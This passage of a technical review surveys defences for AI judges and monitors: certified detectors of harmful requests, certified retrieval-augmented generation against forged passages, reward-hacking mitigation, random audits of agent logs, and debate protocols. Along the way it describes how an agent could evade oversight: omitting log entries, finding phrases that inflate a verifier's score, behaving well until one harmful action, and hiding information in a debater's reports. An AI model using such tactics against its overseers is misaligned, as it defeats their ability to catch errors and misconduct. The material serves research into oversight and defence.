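| Detector | Tokens replaced | Tokens masked | Characters replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
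| Vicuna-7B | 1.02 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.86 | 1.92 | 3.24 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.54 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| GPT-4o | 2.02 | 2.00 | 3.84 |
| Estimated limit set by meaning | 2.12 | 2.12 | 4.04 |

The last row estimates the largest number of tokens an adversary could change and still be unable to remove a request's harmful intent. Chen and colleagues marked the smallest set of tokens that carries this intent in each request and subtracted one from its size. They had no independent annotators, so the estimate is rough. By this estimate, GPT-4o's radius of 2.02 is close to the largest radius one should want on such short requests.

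These radii depend on an extremely low threshold. The detector flags a request if the average score reaches 0.000046, or about one flagged copy in 22,000. If none of 100,000 noisy copies of a request triggers the detector, the true rate is below 0.000046 with 99% confidence. Chen and colleagues chose this threshold using ordinary requests from another collection, MT-Bench, but didn't measure false alarms on a separate set of harmless requests, so the loss of accuracy is unknown.

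A higher threshold quickly removes the guarantee. Averaged over three of the detectors with masking, the radius was 1.64 at the chosen threshold, 1.15 at 0.001, 0.89 at 0.01 and zero at 0.1. The last result follows from the formula, since with β = 0.1 a single substitution could reduce even a perfect score to 0.1. Raising β doesn't solve the problem, because the noise then hides more of the words that make a request harmful. On Llama-3-8B, the radius fell from 1.82 at β = 0.1 to 0.94 at β = 0.5 and 0.12 at β = 0.9.

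The low threshold also means the detector needs a lot of computation. If an attack reduces the average score to 0.0001, the verdict is still "harmful", but only one copy in 10,000 is judged harmful. A detector that samples a hundred copies would almost certainly miss the attack, even if the certificate holds for the exact average. Chen and colleagues drew a million copies per request, and the full set of certificates took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics cards.

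The average radius is larger, 6.41 tokens, for a Llama-3-8B detector when the adversary can change only the end of the text. Chen and colleagues left the first ten tokens untouched, added padding at the end and randomly replaced tokens after the tenth, with β = 0.25. Masking tokens instead gave 6.57. The detector can probably tolerate more noise because the opening of the request stays intact. The radius counts substitutions after the tenth token and doesn't cover a suffix of arbitrary length. It is also well below the 20 optimized tokens that flipped most of the verdicts Gao attacked.

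Longer texts don't necessarily get larger certificates. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the estimated limit set by meaning rose to 14.60 tokens, but the certified radius with masking and β = 0.25 reached only 6.84. At this β and threshold, the formula gives a radius of at most 7 for a text of any length, even if p is 1. If a judge reads an agent's log of several thousand tokens, 7 tokens is a negligible share of it.

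### When one word should change the verdict

These certificates don't cover insertions or deletions, which shift every later token. Chen and colleagues suggest that noise that inserts and deletes tokens might handle these edits, but they leave this to future work. The certificates also don't cover paraphrases, which can replace most of the tokens while keeping the meaning.

An even more basic difficulty is that small edits can change the correct verdict. For example, "all tests now pass" and "all tests now fail" differ by one word. If a judge's verdict on the first sentence has a certified radius of 1, the judge must give the second sentence the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. The same goes for a judge that checks the final number in a mathematical solution. Wherever one token decides whether an answer is right, an accurate judge has a certified radius of zero, and a larger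 radius is a sign of error.

Chen and colleagues found a possible case of this. When GPT-4o restored the masked copies, the average radius rose to 2.76 tokens, above the estimated limit of 2.12. GPT-4o can apparently guess a harmful request from its context even after someone has replaced the words that made it harmful. The detector then keeps flagging a text that may no longer be harmful.

One response is to certify only edits that preserve meaning. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, consider an adversary who swaps words for synonyms. Their method works as follows:

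1. A language model ranks the words of the input by importance and keeps a fixed number of them.
2. The program makes copies in which random words give way to synonyms.
3. It groups the copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group.
4. Language models classify the remaining copies and vote.

The certificate requires the leading class to be ahead of every other class by more than 2γΔ, where Δ is the share of draws an attack can influence, as in ablation, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that represents how well the synonyms preserve the meaning.

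The number of changed words the certificate covers depends heavily on γ. Suppose the shortened input has 20 words, each copy keeps 5 of them, and the vote is 95% to 5%. The certificate covers 2 changed words with γ = 1 and 6 with γ = 0.5. By the theorem of Jia and colleagues, vote shares alone can't justify the additional four, so the guarantee for those four is only as reliable as the assumption behind γ.

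There are other reasons for caution. Unlike a mask, a synonym depends on the word it replaces, so an altered word can still influence a copy that doesn't contain it. An altered input may also produce a different largest group. The radius counts changes to the shortened input, but the adversary edits the full text and may influence which words remain.

### One vote per document

Counting altered documents avoids many of these problems, because a document counts once whether an adversary inserts a word, paraphrases it or rewrites it completely. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) developed a certificate based on this count for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds relevant passages and a language model answers from them. Their method, RobustRAG, runs the model on each passage separately and then combines the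 answers.

Suppose a judge has ten passages and must accept or reject a claim, and an adversary can rewrite any two. If the judge reads all ten together, one forged passage may mislead it. If it reads each passage separately and the majority vote decides, a forged passage controls only its own vote. Suppose the genuine passages produce seven votes to reject, two to accept and one "I don't know". The adversary's best attack turns two reject votes into accept votes, which still leaves five to four for rejection. If the count had been six to three, the same attack would have won by five to four. The verdict is safe if the lead exceeds 2r, where r is the number of passages the adversary can rewrite, so the lead here must exceed 4.

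If the adversary instead adds two forged passages to the search results, pushing out the two lowest-ranked genuine ones, the remaining eight votes must have a lead of more than 2. In both cases the guarantee holds even if the adversary knows the whole system when writing the forged passages. The reasoning is the same as for Hammoudeh and Lowd's partition of pixels, with a passage in place of a block of pixels.

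Open-ended answers are harder to count, since two correct answers may use different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, discards those that appear in too few answers, and has the model answer again using only the remaining keywords. If a keyword needs two appearances, one forged passage can't introduce a new word, but it can supply the second appearance for any word found in only one genuine answer. To certify a question, the program tries every combination of these words and checks that the final answer is right each time. If there are more than 15 of them, it stops without certifying the question. Another version adds up the model's next-token probabilities over the passages, so a forged passage can change a token's total by at most 1.

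Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of several collections, with one forged passage among ten. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-2-7B answered 78% correctly with RobustRAG and 79% without it, and 69% had a certificate. On open-ended questions, two models answered 53% to 71% correctly with RobustRAG, but only 26% to 38% had a certificate. The higher certificate rate on multiple-choice questions is encouraging for judges that accept or reject, because they also choose from a fixed list. The guarantees shrink as the number of forged passages grows, and they disappear when half of the passages are forged.

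A user with a live case cannot calculate a certified accuracy, because that requires the genuine passages and the right answers. For a simple vote, the user can still check whether the lead in the passages at hand exceeds 2r.

The method can give a wrong verdict when the answer depends on combining several passages. Suppose one file shows that an agent copied a customer database, and another contains the rule that forbids it. A judge that reads either file alone finds nothing wrong. All ten readings may then favour acceptance, and the vote would certify the wrong verdict with the widest possible margin.

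RobustRAG can put several passages in each group, but larger groups leave fewer votes. With pairs, ten passages make five groups. Two forged passages can corrupt two of these, so the other three must agree. With groups of three, there are only four groups, and two forged passages can force a tie. Related passages must also end up in the same group. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a complex question into parts that can each be answered from a single passage, but they haven't tested this.

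### Combinations of passages instead of votes

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a successor that queries the language model only once. The program forms every combination of a few passages and turns each combination into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then looks for the smallest region that is centred on one combination and contains more than half of them. The model receives a weighted average of the embeddings of the passages in that central combination.

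More than half of the combinations must be free of forged passages. If two of ten passages are forged, combinations of three fail this requirement, because only 56 of the 120 are clean. With pairs, 28 of 45 are clean, so the requirement holds.

The certificate is also weaker than RobustRAG's. It limits how far the forged passages can move the final embedding, but the model's answer may still change within that limit. The limits are also wide. For Mistral-7B under one standard attack, they averaged between 70 and 79 degrees, and two embeddings 90 degrees apart have no similarity. The paper states that the guarantee doesn't require clean and forged passages to be clearly separated, but later assumes they are to show that the central combination is clean.

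The practical results are better than the guarantee. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, that Tan and colleagues measured when they retrieved eight passages per question and forged about a fifth of them.

| Model and question set | No attack: no defence | No attack: RobustRAG | No attack: PRA-RAG | Attack: no defence | Attack: RobustRAG | Attack: PRA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 61 | 67 | 60 | 26 | 66 | 62 |
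| Mistral-7B, MS-MARCO | 58 | 61 | 57 | 33 | 66 | 63 |
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 55 | 57 | 49 | 17 | 56 | 37 |
| Vicuna-7B, Natural Questions | 67 | 48 | 53 | 31 | 40 | 49 |
| Vicuna-7B, MS-MARCO | 73 | 59 | 63 | 35 | 40 | 68 |
| Vicuna-7B, HotpotQA | 55 | 44 | 50 | 23 | 31 | 49 |

Under attack, RobustRAG is more accurate with Mistral, and PRA-RAG is more accurate with Vicuna. PRA-RAG gave the wrong answer the attacker wanted in 0% to 3% of cases, compared with 7% to 24% for RobustRAG. PRA-RAG also took about 6 seconds per question, while RobustRAG took 26 or 27.

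In the table, RobustRAG doesn't do especially badly on HotpotQA, even though that dataset's questions are meant to require several passages. Without an attack, it slightly improved Mistral's accuracy on HotpotQA and lowered Vicuna's by 11 points, a smaller drop than on the other two datasets. Perhaps one passage, or the model's own knowledge, is often enough to answer these questions, but a judge that examines private records can't count on either.

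### Certificates that involve a judge's own errors

Sometimes a judge is part of the certification procedure. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) add random noise to copies of an image, have a model respond to each copy, and use a language model to sort the responses into harmful and harmless. The procedure certifies the majority label against small changes to the image, but not to the text. They prove that the certificate remains valid with an imperfect judge whose error rate is below one half.

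But the proof assumes that the judge mistakes harmful responses for harmless ones at the same rate as it makes the opposite error. Suppose 40% of the responses are harmless, and the judge mistakes a fifth of the harmful ones for harmless but never the reverse. It will count 52% as harmless, and the system could certify the wrong majority. Such one-sided errors are realistic, since the chat models in Gao's study missed harmful responses in far more cases than they wrongly flagged harmless ones.

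A related kind of certificate for reward models covers changes to the model's parameters instead. During reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores them. Training makes a response more likely if its score is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate how much the reward model's parameters would have to change to move a response's score to the other side of the average.

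SignCert-PO calculates the radius using only the last layer, which multiplies a list of internal features by a list of weights. The radius is the difference between a response's score and the group's average score, divided by the distance between its features and the group's average features. SignCert-PO then multiplies each response's training update by 1 − ε/radius. If a response scores 0.6 above average and its features are at a distance of 2 from the group's average, the radius is 0.3. With ε = 0.1, its update keeps two thirds of its size. A response with a radius of 0.05 gets a factor of −1, which reverses its update.

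Ono and colleagues report that this reduced reward hacking, in which scores rise but quality doesn't, and beat other methods in most of their comparisons. The certificate guarantees only that small changes to the last layer's weights won't move a response's score across the average. The model being trained changes the text, not those weights, and the certificate doesn't limit how much a different wording can raise the score. If the reward model gives much higher scores for some irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone, a bad response with that feature can score far above average and have a large radius.

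## Defences when the adversary picks the evidence

A certificate limits what an adversary can achieve by altering a few features, but it gives much less protection against one that only chooses which true features the judge sees.

### Why a certificate on the judge's view is not enough

Suppose a judge sees 4 of 36 cells, with the hidden cells marked by a separate symbol. Swapping one shown cell for another changes two positions, because one cell becomes hidden and another becomes visible. A certified radius of 2 for this input therefore covers any single swap.

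To cover free selection, the certificate would have to hold when all k shown cells are replaced, which changes 2k positions. But any two views of k cells differ in at most 2k positions, even if they come from different images, because all the other positions are hidden in both. If the judge's verdict on even one 4-cell view had a certified radius of 8, the judge would have to give that verdict on every 4-cell view of every image. It would be perfectly robust but useless, because its verdict wouldn't depend on the image.

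Smaller radii leave most views uncovered, and the adversary can show one of those. A radius of 2 around a given view covers 128 of the same image's 58,904 other views, a radius of 4 covers 3,104, and a radius of 6 covers 22,944, or 39%.

L0 distance is the wrong measure here because it does not depend on whether a cell is genuine. A radius of 8 covers four genuine cells from elsewhere in the image, but it also covers four cells from a different image, for which the verdict should change. A useful guarantee would cover only genuine cells from the image being judged. Soundness in Merlin-Arthur training has this form, but for large inputs a tester can measure it only against particular adversaries.

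### Evidence that the judge draws itself

A judge can take the choice away from the adversary by drawing its own evidence at random, as randomized ablation does. In the 36-cell game, averaging over random masks was about as accurate as debate. This defence requires access to the full input. If an agent supplies its own log, it can omit entries before the judge draws any, so a separate program that the agent can't edit has to keep the log.

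Random parts of the input must also be informative. They usually are in images, but documents can be very different.

Suppose an agent's log has 1,000 lines, and any one of five lines is enough to show that the agent broke a rule. A judge that reads 50 random lines misses all five about 77% of the time. If the judge instead needs all five lines to recognize the problem, its chance of seeing them is about one in four million.

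Voting over many draws doesn't help here, just as it doesn't when the answer is on one line of a long book. About 77% of draws show nothing wrong, so the vote accepts the agent's work every time. The ablation formula gives this wrong verdict a certified radius of 6 lines.

The judge could instead reject the work if any draw contains a violation. Its chance of finding one then depends on how many different lines it reads. To find at least one of the five violating lines 95% of the time, it has to read about 450 lines, or nearly half of the log. One forged line can also get honest work rejected under this rule.

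### Random checks on what the overseen system supplies

Random checks can do more when the overseen system first commits to a claim about the whole record. Suppose the system states that all 1,000 lines of a log comply with a rule, and the judge checks 50 of them at random. A single violation refutes the claim, but if the log contains five, the judge has only about a 23% chance of finding at least one, which is too low to rely on in a single case.

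Even a low detection rate may discourage false claims in training. If the agent gains a fixed reward when a false claim succeeds and receives a penalty when the judge catches it, the agent loses reward on average by making false claims once the penalty exceeds 3.4 times the gain. With a single violation, the detection rate falls to 5%, and the penalty has to exceed 19 times the gain.

Large penalties require a very accurate judge. If the judge flags 1% of innocent lines as violations, and its errors are independent, it will penalize an honest agent in about 39% of cases. Training would then teach the agent to avoid making claims, or to write lines the judge won't flag.

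Random checks can also limit how often a cheap judge's errors go unnoticed. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, combine a weak verifier, which gives each answer a score from 0 to 1, with a strong verifier such as a human expert. Their method works as follows:

1. If the score is above an upper threshold, the system usually accepts the answer. If it is below a lower threshold, the system usually rejects it.
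2. If the score is between the thresholds, the strong verifier decides.
3. The strong verifier also decides a small random share of the cases with very high or very low scores.
4. The system adjusts its thresholds after each strong check, so that the error rates move towards targets that the developer has set.

The random checks in step 3 are essential. Suppose the upper threshold is 0.98 and an agent finds a phrase that raises the score of any wrong answer to 0.99. Without random checks, the system would accept every such answer and never detect the errors.

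Suppose the strong verifier checks one in 20 of these answers, and the developer wants the system to accept at most 5% of wrong answers. On average, 19 wrong answers get through before the strong verifier catches one. With a step size of 0.01, that error raises the threshold by 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 0.19, to 1.17. No score can exceed 1, so the strong verifier now decides every case that the system would otherwise have accepted. Each further wrong answer lowers the threshold by 0.0005, so the phrase works again only after about 360 of them. By then, the system has accepted 19 of about 380 wrong answers, or 5%.

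Kiyani and colleagues prove that the error rates stay close to their targets without assuming anything about the answers or the quality of the weak verifier. The proof allows the answers to depend on the results of earlier checks, so in principle the guarantee covers an agent that adapts, provided it can't predict which cases the strong verifier will check. But the bound can be well above the target. With a step size of 0.05 and random checks on one case in ten, it is about 10 percentage points above after 10,000 wrong answers, with 95% confidence.

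Their experiments had no adversary. On small Sudoku puzzles, using the strong verifier for every step solved 44.2% with 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. Their method solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks, and the weak verifier alone solved 33.6%. The savings were smaller on hard mathematics problems, where the weak verifier's scores were less decisive. Accuracy there was 60% with 2 strong checks per problem and 63.5% with 2.8.

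The guarantee also covers only the average over many cases, so an agent that needs just one harmful action accepted could behave well until it attempts that action. The strong verifier must itself be reliable, which is hard to arrange for work that no person can evaluate.

### A critic that knows where to look

A critic that has read the whole log can point to the line the agent left out, so the judge has to check one line instead of reading 450. This is the main reason to expect a critic to help when the agent picks the evidence, and it is consistent with earlier experiments in which debaters quoted from a passage the judge couldn't read.

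Elasky and colleagues tested critics with a judge that was the weaker model but could see everything. The critic therefore couldn't reveal missing evidence, though it could point to an untested case. These results are only indirect evidence about judges that see only part of the evidence.

The stronger model answers a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, agrees or disagrees with the answer. Both copies give two rounds of speeches, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct. In the consultancy version, the first copy defends its answer without a critic.

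Elasky and colleagues measure success by macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. The F1 score for "incorrect", for example, combines the share of the judge's "incorrect" verdicts that are right with the share of incorrect answers it finds. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%.

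The table shows how much debate raised macro-F1 over consultancy, in percentage points. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (95% interval) | Judge checked: consultancy (%) | Judge checked: debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99 | 98 |
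| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67 | 53 |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge alone at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. On the first pairing, the critic's own verdicts had a macro-F1 of about 86%, compared with 66% for the judge when it saw only the answer. On the last two pairings, the critic was slightly worse than the judge or less than one point better, so the judge had little or nothing to gain from it. The results can't be explained by the stronger model being better at checking answers than at producing them, because that was true in all five pairings and debate helped in only three.

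The judge also has to check what the critic tells it. The two judges that gained nothing did less checking once a critic was present, and the gpt-oss judge's checking rate fell from 82% to 31%. They seem to have treated the critic's opinion as testimony to summarize. Claude Opus labelled the transcripts for this analysis, and no person verified its labels, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact rates. The study can't show which condition matters more, because it had only five pairings and both conditions failed in the same two.

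The gains also depend on how weak the judge is. On the first pairing, a simpler prompt improved the judge's performance under consultancy and reduced the gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points. With the original prompt and the 122B model as the judge, the gain was 3.3 points. With the simpler prompt and the 122B judge, it was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance.

Even in the three pairings where debate helped, the published error rates imply that the judges still accepted about 22% (Gemini), 33% (Qwen) and 47% (Claude) of the wrong answers. These answers were models' failed attempts to solve the problems, so an adversary that searched for convincing wrong answers might fool the judges more often.

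Rebuttals added almost nothing. In the three successful pairings, a judge that saw only the answer and the critic's first message had a macro-F1 statistically indistinguishable from that in full debate, and 94% to 99% of its verdicts were the same. This shorter format used about half as many tokens. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, which the study didn't test. A second consultant was not an effective substitute for the critic. It made no detectable difference in the first pairing and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points in the last.

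### One objection that worked and one that didn't

One programming problem asks for a tree with n nodes in which the subtree sizes add up to s. A node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it. The stronger model's program rejected a request as impossible if s was less than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, when all the other nodes hang directly from the root.

Without a critic, the judge checked the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, found no errors and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum sum, the judge derived it for itself and tried n = 3 and s = 3, which neither model had tested. The smallest possible sum for three nodes is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the program should have rejected the request, and the judge changed its verdict.

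In another problem, the correct output for n = 0 was 1, but the program printed 4. The critic identified this case, though it misstated the program's output as 0. The gpt-oss judge made a table of test cases and wrote that the program had a special rule for n = 0, which it did not. The judge accepted the wrong program with a stated confidence of 99%. Pointing to the right evidence is therefore not enough if the judge invents the result of the check. A judge that ran the program would have avoided this error.

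Critics can also invent problems. They objected to correct answers in 3.0% to 10.7% of all programming cases, sometimes after tracing the code incorrectly. On the logic puzzles, they did so in less than 2% of cases, perhaps because it is harder to make a false objection plausible there.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal recommend that developers carry out an audit before relying on a critic. Developers would first measure, on a small set of labelled cases, whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge does, and then read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. This is sensible, but it requires labelled cases that resemble the work the judge will oversee.

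A critic whose only aim is to change the verdict also has no reason to object to slanted evidence for a correct conclusion. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study this in a theoretical protocol where a debater reports a probability at each step of a computation. The debater can shift every report by too little to lose the debate, and use the shifts to convey information about an unrelated question. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Comparing reports across several rounds makes persistent shifts easier to detect but gives the judge more work. A debater could use the same freedom in choosing among true arguments, so a correct verdict doesn't guarantee that the judge got a balanced picture.

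### Flaws that neither side can find

The main objection to relying on critics is that some flaws are too hard to locate. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe people debating physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often construct an "obfuscated argument", which both debaters knew was wrong although neither could find the error.

For example, a quick test can show that a large number has factors without finding any of them. A dishonest debater could claim that such a number has no factors, because it has none below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but would have to factor the number to find out which. Bob could win the prime-counting debate described earlier because, unlike the honest debater here, he always knew which half of the range was wrong.

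Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this form. They worry more about ordinary arguments with many plausible steps. Suppose a 1,000-step argument is invalid because of a single error. The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A judge that checks 50 random steps misses the error 95% of the time, so it can hardly tell the flawed argument from a sound one.

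The judge can't reject every long argument whose critic fails to find an error, because a dishonest critic could then defeat any sound one by claiming it contains an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge may be able to trust an argument only if random checks would expose its flaws. The argument must be either short enough to check thoroughly or robust enough that only many errors could make its conclusion false. A critic would then offer much less advantage over random checks than the one-line example suggests.

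### A critic that only has to estimate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a protocol in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, defends an answer. Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice divides the claim into a few subclaims that together support it, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true.
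3. Alice picks a subclaim and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice gains in proportion to the size of Bob's error if she is right about its direction, and loses if she is wrong. In the early rounds, the protocol measures the error by comparing Bob's previous estimate with what his new estimates imply. In the last round, it uses the human judgment.

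Suppose Alice gives ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and claims that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false, so her average gain is zero. She can profit only if she knows more than Bob about where the error is, which she doesn't in an obfuscated argument.

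Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can do this against any Alice, using a limited multiple of her computing power. The result holds on average over the questions, so the judge may still be wrong about particular ones. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, which a July 2026 version fixed by changing the definition of stability.

An honest Alice can win only if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the conclusion depends on the majority. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

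A chain of ten conditions that must all hold is less stable, with ρ equal to 10. A dishonest Bob could say a safe plan is certainly unsafe while giving each condition a 90% chance of holding. His estimates would be consistent with exactly one condition failing, and Alice could gain only 0.1 by challenging any of them. The protocol compensates by rewarding later rounds more heavily, but this weakens the training signal. With d rounds, getting a useful signal takes on the order of ρ^d debates.

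Challenging random subclaims instead takes about q^d debates, where q is the number of subclaims per round. For q = 10, ρ = 4 and d = 5, that means roughly 100,000 debates instead of 1,000. Since ρ is at most q, the reduction is large only when q is well above ρ. But the proof's bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for q = 10. The proof treats q as a small constant, and it is unknown whether a practical version could avoid this factor.

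If a true claim has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it. This is safer than accepting a false claim, but it would exclude many mathematical proofs, where every step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check such proofs and using debate for the rest. They leave open how to handle systematic errors in human judgment, which Alice could exploit in the last round. The protocol is supported by a proof but not by experiments.

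### Which defence fits which threat

Training the judge on selected evidence is the other option. The table compares it with random checks and critics.

| Defence | What it needs | Threat it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge draws random evidence | A full record that the overseen system can't edit, and random parts that are informative | Chosen evidence, and also altered evidence if the alterations are few | Strong for images; the 1,000-line log shows how it fails when a few lines decide the question |
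| A stronger verifier checks random cases | A reliable verifier, and checks that the system can't predict | Repeated use of the same error, whether the evidence is chosen or altered | A proof that covers adaptive behaviour; experiments by Kiyani and colleagues without an adversary |
| A critic | A critic that classifies better than the judge, a judge that checks objections, and flaws that the critic can find | Omitted evidence and untested cases, and also alterations that the critic can expose | Gains on three of the five pairings tested by Elasky and colleagues, with nothing hidden from the judge |
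| Training the judge on selected evidence | Correct labels, and a training adversary as strong as any later one | Chosen evidence similar to that seen in training | Large gains for small image classifiers with a label for every training image |

The right defence depends on how the decisive evidence is distributed. If it is spread throughout the record, the judge can sample the record at random, which takes little compute and doesn't require trusting another model. If it is in a few lines, the judge needs help finding them, and a critic is useful only to the extent that it can find them.

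Developers can also combine these defences. A judge assisted by a critic could serve as the weak verifier in the method of Kiyani and colleagues, and random strong checks would then show how often the assisted judge fails. Each strong check also provides a correct label for a case that the overseen system has influenced, and training the judge requires such labels. However, the labels would be scarce and would cover only cases that the strong verifier can decide.
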